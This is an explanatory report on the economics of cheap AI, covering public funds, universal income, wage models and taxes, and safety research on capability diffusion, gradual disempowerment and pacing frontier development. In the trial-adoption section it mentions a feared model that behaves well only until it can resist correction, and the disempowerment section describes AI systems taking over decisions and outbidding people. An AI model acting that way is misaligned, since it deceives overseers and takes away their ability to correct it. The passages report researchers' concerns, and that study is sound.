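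His 2026 plan for a public fund is much smaller than the 2021 one. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* describes it as a one-off gift to the US government of about $800 billion in shares, made up of 5% of the shares in six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, after which the fund would be empty. That is about $560 a year for each of 250 million adults, one twenty-fourth of the 2021 figure.

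Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion for a population less than 2% the size of America's. To match that per person, the US would need a fund of more than $110 trillion. A fund that started with $800 billion and paid out 4% a year would give each adult $128 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory 50% stake instead. A stake of that size in the same six companies would give each adult $1,280 a year at the same payout rate.

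### "Too cheap to meter"

Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within grasp. A month later he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the past five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). That would be a total drop of more than 100,000-fold, far larger than the thousandfold drop Appenzeller found for GPT-3's level of performance.

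The phrase "too cheap to meter" dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity that cheap. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but customers also had to pay for the power stations, which were expensive.

Data centres have a similar cost structure, since most of their yearly cost comes from building and equipping them. Altman says robots will eventually build the data centres, bringing the cost of intelligence close to the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about three-thousandths of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chat answer in the earlier billing example cost 2.6 cents, several hundred times as much, though it came from a different company's model. AI companies would need cheap construction and chips to close most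 of that gap, so very cheap AI depends on cheap physical goods. In the meantime, sellers have been adding usage-based charges, as GitHub did with Copilot.

### Musk's universal high income

Musk promises more than Altman but gives fewer details. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, reports that Musk again predicted a universal high income at the White House in September. At an investment conference he raised this to "universal extremely high income" and said that a superintelligence could make anyone a castle "as a side project". His remarks in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* include no amount, source of money or date.

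Musk expects output to grow faster than the supply of money, according to Buzzarena's *Elon Musk et Anthropic commencent à reverser l'argent de l'IA aux humains*. Prices would then fall, so a government could send out new money without causing inflation. If output tripled while the money in circulation only doubled, for example, the average price would fall by a third. This argument addresses inflation in general, but not the price of things in fixed supply, because people would spend some of their cheques bidding for the same houses.

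His one specific offer is a single SpaceX share for every child in America in 2027, which he calls the first of many. At $146 a share, that would cost about $10.5 billion.

### From cheap thinking to cheap goods

Suppose thinking makes up 40% of the cost of a product. If AI does that part for a tenth of the price, the product gets 36% cheaper. If AI does it for free, the product gets 40% cheaper, and further progress in AI can't reduce the price.

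The limit is less strict if suppliers' costs fall too. Altman makes this point when he says that labour is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain. Suppose every company spends 40% of its costs on thinking, 40% on parts from other companies and 20% on things AI can't make cheaper. If thinking becomes free, the new price p, as a share of the old one, has to cover only the cheaper parts and the last 20%, so p = 0.4p + 0.2. The price falls to a third of its old level, rather than to 60% as it would if parts didn't get cheaper.

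"Moore's law for everything" would require prices to halve every two years. That is a 32-fold fall in a decade, so 97% of the cost would have to disappear. Robots would have to do the physical work and build more robots. Natural resources would then limit how far prices could fall. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that these resources account for less than 5% of income. If only that 5% remained, prices could fall 20-fold, and halving every two years would reach that point in under nine years. Companies might then learn to use fewer resources per product, but for prices to keep halving for decades, they would have to halve that use every two years.

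### What could get more expensive

Land is the clearest case of fixed supply. If everyone's income doubles, buyers can offer twice as much for a flat in central London, but the number of flats stays the same. Energy supply is less fixed because companies can build power stations, but this takes years, and data centres compete with households for energy in the meantime. The Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* covers why energy is the binding constraint on building chips.

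Status goods are things people value partly because others can't have them. Even if every applicant to a famous university has an excellent AI tutor, the university will have the same number of places, and families will spend their new wealth competing for those places in other ways.

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why some services get more expensive. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day. Suppose a concert takes eight hours of musicians' time, a factory worker makes one lamp an hour, and both earn the same. The concert costs as much as eight lamps. If better machines let the factory worker make ten lamps an hour, factory wages rise, and concert halls have to match them or lose their musicians. The concert now costs as much as 80 lamps. But it still costs eight hours' pay, so the factory worker can afford as many concerts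 as before and far more lamps.

Healthcare and higher education, two of the costs that Altman says have risen, partly fit this pattern. AI doctors and teachers could break it wherever people accept them. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas tells Patel that he expects some services to stay scarce because customers value the human involvement itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the work of checking what AI has done and taking legal responsibility for it to stay scarce too.

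In Baumol's example, musicians' pay rose because factories would otherwise have hired them. If robots do the factory work, concerts may get cheaper because musicians will have no better job to leave for.

### Where wages end up

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out the long-run result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Employers then won't pay a person more than it would cost to use compute for the same job:

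wage = compute needed for the job × what a unit of compute could earn elsewhere

If a job needs five units of compute and each could earn $10 an hour elsewhere, the wage is $50 an hour. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to compute, so each unit keeps its value and wages settle at a level above zero. Total wages need not fall below today's, because AGI adds to what the economy can produce without taking away anything people could already do. Labour's share of income still goes to zero. In this invented example, all human workers together can do as much as 100 units of compute:

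| Units of compute | Total income per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $100,000 | $1,000 | 1% |

In the last row, workers can buy as many lamps as in the first. But total income has risen 50-fold, and if land prices have risen as much, the same wage buys a fiftieth as much land.

The result also assumes that the compute needed for each job eventually stops falling. Until then, better software keeps lowering the most an employer will pay a person for the same work. If an agent can fully do an hour of an engineer's work for $12 this year and $1.20 next year, the most an engineer can earn for that hour falls from $12 to $1.20. The tenfold yearly fall in prices that Altman celebrates would cut the pay of anyone competing with AI on those terms by the same factor, unless a chip shortage kept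 prices up.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the path to that point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that the simplest are automated first. Each newly automated task pushes workers into those that remain, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines raises output and the demand for the remaining tasks, which raises wages. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages can rise for years and then collapse as automation approaches it, even before machines can do the last task. Rising wages in the late 2020s would therefore be consistent with either outcome.

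The two models are more similar than they sound, because both tie pay under full automation to the cost of a machine that does the same work. The convergence Restrepo describes would therefore mean a collapse in pay for anyone who now earns far more than that.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, cover an earlier stage, when people still build the AI. Pay then depends on how a worker's job relates to it:

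| Type of worker | Examples | Pay as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace them | Customer service staff, routine programmers | Falls |
| AI can't replace them, and they don't build it | Nurses, teachers, many managers | Rises in line with GDP |
| They build AI | Machine learning engineers | Rises faster than GDP |

Replaceable workers' pay has to match the price of AI, because employers can use either. The builders' pay rises with AI's productivity, because the AI industry competes with other employers for them. During the transition, the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay is proportional to AI productivity raised to the power 1/c, where c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI. If c is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. The number of people in each group doesn't affect the ratio, so a retraining programme could help the people who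 switch without narrowing the gap.

This model can't address Restrepo's main concern because nobody in it owns capital, so all income goes to workers when AI companies compete. It is better suited to studying inequality between workers in the next few years than a world in which machines build machines. Trammell and Patel expect the owners of robots to eventually receive all income in that world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts their arithmetic but objects that they assume people will still own the robots and be able to enforce their property rights.

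### Cash, shares and taxes

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the gains from AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They reason that income goes to inputs that are essential to production and hard to increase. Software can be copied onto every available machine, so the scarce inputs become the chips and robots that run it. The token market of 2026 is at least consistent with this, since chip rents rose while token prices fell. The table gives their main findings for a fully automated economy where all tax revenue funds equal cash payments.

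| Remedy | Effect on inequality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in capital for everyone | Lowers inequality of both wealth and income | Fails if people can sell their stakes |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Lowers income inequality, but a few people still own the capital | Owners can move or hide it |
| Permits that companies must buy to build chips and robots | Same as a capital tax | Needs close monitoring, but is harder to evade |
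| Tax on land or energy | Probably lowers income inequality | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Lowers income inequality, but less than a capital tax | Misses output that AI uses for its own purposes |
| Tax on tokens | None in the long run | Software's share of income shrinks |

In the short run, a token tax could be more effective than a capital tax because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also favour different taxes at different stages, with consumption taxes most useful while labour income is declining and capital taxes becoming the main tax after full automation.

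Growiec and colleagues treat an equal cash payment as neutral for inequality before accounting for how it is funded. Such a payment leaves the dollar gap between incomes unchanged but lowers their ratio. If people earning $20,000 and $100,000 each receive $10,000, the richer person goes from having five times the poorer person's income to 3.7 times. The more serious problem with cash is that a fixed sum shrinks relative to average income. In an economy growing 20% a year, it would lose half its relative value in under four years, while shares in capital would keep up automatically.

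**Incentives.** Trials of basic income have generally found that people work only slightly less. But the trials were mostly temporary, so participants had good reason to keep their jobs, and no country has a permanent scheme. Lower investment is a bigger concern, particularly if growth depends on machines. At a 7% return, Altman's 2.5% yearly tax on the value of companies would take more than a third of what investors earn. He admits that it would encourage companies to pay out cash instead of reinvesting it. A single transfer of shares avoids these effects only if investors believe it won't happen again.

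Jackson and Kanik find that redistribution could leave every group of workers better off than before AI. Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living requires a tax on AI's builders that rises and then falls, because growth eventually makes that support easier to afford. Giving everyone an equal share of the gains requires a tax that keeps rising. If one company controls AI, a tax on its profits would at first raise too little to compensate displaced workers.

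Owners would have reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own income. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder because this would insure them against regulation and losses. A treasury with $800 billion in AI shares would lose money if strict rules lowered their value. Anthropic has voluntarily set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund that may pay people directly. Buzzarena cites an estimate that these shares are worth $75–100 billion, or $300–400 for each American adult if the fund gave all of it to them.

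The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) objects that a basic income fund holding an AI company's stock is worth only as much as that stock. This is less of a problem than it seems, because AI shares should do well if AI replaces many workers, making them useful insurance against job losses. They would fail as insurance if competition also wiped out the profits, as a long price war could. A fund that also held shares in chipmakers, robot makers and ordinary companies would be safer. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a diversified fund but, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, doesn't specify who would pay for it.

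**Countries that own little AI.** Altman's fund would pay Americans, and Musk's cheques and shares would go to them too. Suppose another country has a national income of $100 billion, and foreign AI replaces workers who earned $30 billion of it. The AI companies charge $10 billion for the same work. Local customers save $20 billion, but the workers lose $30 billion, so the country is $10 billion poorer unless those workers produce at least $10 billion doing something else. Growiec and colleagues point out that measured inequality could even fall in such a country, because the people who gain most live elsewhere.

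A government can't levy a capital tax on data centres abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a shared fund on their sales in each country, which would give governments without AI companies something to tax. Sellers could respond by raising prices there, and local customers would then pay part of the tax. A "personal AGI" for everyone would let people in these countries use AI but wouldn't give them a share of what its owners earn.

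## What safety researchers say about cheap and abundant AI

Many safety researchers agree with AI companies that AI will be powerful and cheap, and that is largely why they worry. Cheap AI is useful to anyone with a computer, including people who want to break into a hospital's network or design a virus.

### How dangerous abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, so the developers with the biggest budgets keep reaching new abilities first.

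If an ability first appears in a $1 billion training run and the cost of reaching it falls tenfold a year, a mid-sized company can train such a model for $10 million after two years, and a hobbyist can do it for $10,000 after five. The original developer, still spending $1 billion, has a much better model by then. If the ability is dangerous, those years are the time available to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test for dangerous abilities, warn governments and use their better models for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models do.

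Developers who publish their models' weights shorten this period a great deal, because nobody else then has to pay for training. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the rate Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities, the price of an ability also falls by about three-quarters in four months. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor what people do with it.

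The four-month figure is only a rough guide to danger. The index measures general capability rather than skill at hacking or virology, and its scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, has a range of 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, which gives defenders some extra time.

Whether a better model is enough for defence depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to all its customers, so a lead of a few months helps a lot. In biology, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The lead also matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. The access effect is therefore most worrying in biology.

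### When capability comes from inference

An open-weight model is less dangerous if it needs a lot of expensive computing to be useful. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what would happen if developers improved their models mainly by using more inference. Anyone who stole the weights would still have to pay to run them. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the developer could do only 1% as many tasks on release day. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. But if prices fell tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in two years.

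The same change weakens laws that rely on training compute. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing models, in which each factor of ten in inference is worth 0.7 factors of ten in pre-training:

effective factors of ten = factors of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference

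If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference, this adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 factors of ten to its effective training compute. It then performs like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above both thresholds.

Ord concedes that many models can't use that much inference because their performance levels off, and raising the plateau takes skilled research. Cost is another limit, since an answer that normally costs 10 cents would cost $1,000. Most users would pay that only for a few important tasks, though an attacker might need only a few. The plateaus have been rising, however. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

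Adding inference to the thresholds would be awkward, because the same model could fall above or below them depending on how someone used it. Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold rule attaches any duty to inference. It proposes keeping the thresholds as a first screen and adding separate measures for models in use. That seems sensible, since a screen that misses some models still saves regulators from examining thousands of harmless ones.

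Developers can also use compute-heavy inference in training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program played better when it searched many moves ahead. DeepMind trained it to predict the results of its own searches, which improved the moves it chose without searching and therefore its next searches, and repeated the cycle many times. After 40 days, the program played at the level of a human professional without searching, and far better than any person when it searched.

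Ord doesn't know whether this would work for language models in general. Go has a clear winner, unlike most office work. If it did work, a company could have a far more capable model than the public knew about. The EU's threshold would help little because, by Ord's account, it requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. Inspectors inside the companies, like the METR researchers who visited Anthropic, could help.

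### Losing leverage along with work

People could also lose out without any attack or accident. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, which economists call the resource curse. In most other countries, governments and companies have a selfish reason to keep people educated and healthy, because people's work produces income. If AI does that work instead, this reason disappears. Workers can do little about it, because strikes don't work when employers don't need their labor.

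Suppose $10 billion spent on schools raises wages by $50 billion. With a 30% tax on wages, the government gets $15 billion back. If AI makes the skills taught in those schools worth only a tenth as much, the government gets $1.5 billion back, and it will keep funding the schools only if it cares about them for reasons other than tax revenue.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone being selfish. It has six steps:

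1. The economy, governments and culture now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because all three need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI pursues the rewards more effectively.
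5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that gets rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more.
6. People end up unable to control resources or events, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and workers receive about 60% of GDP, so human wants and human work drive most of the economy. Restrepo's model, in which labour's share of income goes to zero, would end much of that human influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

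People might notice and vote to stop it, since votes don't depend on having a job. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies although few of them work, but they live in countries that still need their children's work and taxes, and where the police and soldiers who enforce the law are human and can refuse orders. Norway is a better example because it stayed a generous democracy after it became rich from oil, though its democracy was already strong before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work. Drago and Laine also see democracy as part of the answer, and want to bring institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful.

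Broad ownership would deal more directly with the loss of income. If all citizens owned a share of the chips and AI companies, their spending would still shape what the economy produces. But the shares would have to be large. An $800 billion public fund that paid each American adult $128 a year, as in the earlier example, wouldn't give anyone much influence. Owners could also leave every decision to AI because it decides better and faster, which would still be relative disempowerment. The shares would keep their value only as long as courts and governments protected them.

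Both remedies would be much easier to introduce while employers still need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a convincing case that human influence could shrink, but a weaker one that people would end up unable to survive. That outcome would require voters and governments to fail repeatedly, over years of increasingly obvious harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A society in that much trouble might well stop approving data centres.

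### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones weighed growth against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how long society should run AI if it makes income grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. He assumed that society could stop at any time and keep the gains.

The answer depends on how much people value extra income. The table multiplies the chance of survival by the value of life at the new income. The value of life today is 6, because Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In the third column, every doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of life, so life at c times today's income is worth 6 + ln c. In the last column, extra income soon adds very little, and life is worth 7 − 1/c, which never reaches 7.

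| Years of AI | Income and chance of survival | Score if every doubling counts equally | Score if extra income soon matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times today's, 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 times, 95% | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 55 times, 67% | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 times, 37% | 5.9 | 2.6 |

On the first view, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three risk of extinction. On the second, it is to stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to build it. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because it could then save lives as well as end them. People who care about future generations should accept less risk.

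The example treats the yearly risk as fixed, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it depends on the choices of AI developers and governments. In Jones's model, on the cautious view, halving the yearly risk to 0.5% extends the best running time from 4.5 to 11 years and raises final income from 1.6 to 3 times today's level. Safety work that slightly delays growth can therefore lead to more growth in the end.

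Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a related argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), favoring gradual adoption because society can learn about the risks while it waits. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new system does permanent damage, and a year of use will show whether it does. Using it everywhere would bring benefits of 10 a year if it is safe and damage of 200 if it isn't. Using it in only a tenth of the economy for the first year would give up expected benefits of 7.2 (80% of 9) but avoid expected damage of 36 (20% of 180).

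Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up if nothing goes wrong. Companies left to themselves will move too fast, because other people bear part of the damage. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

The argument works only if a small trial reveals the danger. A trial would probably show that a model gives bad medical advice, but it might not show that a model will behave well only until it has enough power to resist correction, which is the failure many safety researchers fear most.

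### Checking as the scarce input

Someone also has to look at the results of a trial, and people's time doesn't get cheaper when compute does. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of having AI do a task will keep falling while the cost of checking the result will not, so more and more work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

Companies will often have reason to skip checking an AI agent's work. Suppose a job is worth $100, costs $1 to run and $40 to check thoroughly. In 2% of cases the agent makes a mistake that costs $5,000. The company pays $500 of that, and other people pay the rest.

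| | Company's average gain | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| With checking | $59 | $59 |
| Without checking | $89 | −$1 |

Free tokens would save the company only another dollar, so lower token prices don't solve this problem. Making the company pay the full $5,000 would solve it, because the company would then lose money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind.

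Some safety researchers also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Experts learn their trade in junior jobs, which AI may replace first, and senior staff produce the records that companies use to train AI to replace them. Using one AI to check another is risky if both miss the same errors.

Ordinary software can do some of the checking. It could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct proof. Programmers can sometimes state exactly what a correct program must do, but nobody can state exactly what makes a business plan or a diagnosis correct.

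### Anthropic's delay and the case against slowing down

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend), and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

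Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of a two-to-three-day delay in dangerous capabilities. Research continues during the pause, so the company can start training in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also excludes Anthropic's other measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that the company is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Six weeks of security work could also be useful even if the next model arrives only days later.

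Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if applied throughout a period of very rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer wait would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but waiting seems to work better than delaying one training run, because it slows the loop in which AI improves AI.

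Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knows when training would have started, and that the company's stock-market filing had already mentioned the delay in October. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop.

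Amodei rejects stopping AI development because he believes authoritarian states might get there first, AI will do a great deal of good, and companies can build it safely. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, say delay would postpone new cures and abundant robotic labour, though they want the government to prepare for a slowdown in case it becomes necessary. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a six-week delay would leave income about 0.9% lower from then on. On the less cautious view in Jones's model, the delay is worth that loss if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points.

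Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that America's lead over China is large enough to manage the first problem, and that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely. Lifland agrees with Amodei that China matters but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the US should pause now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. If Amodei is right that a year or two of careful work would be enough, a domestic slowdown could provide the time, but nobody has good evidence on how long it would take.

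A pause on frontier research wouldn't end the economic gains from AI. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could drive years of growth as companies build data centres and learn to use the models. That seems right for a pause of a few years, but prices would probably fall more slowly, because developers wouldn't have better models to distil into cheap ones.

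An international agreement looks unlikely for now. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".
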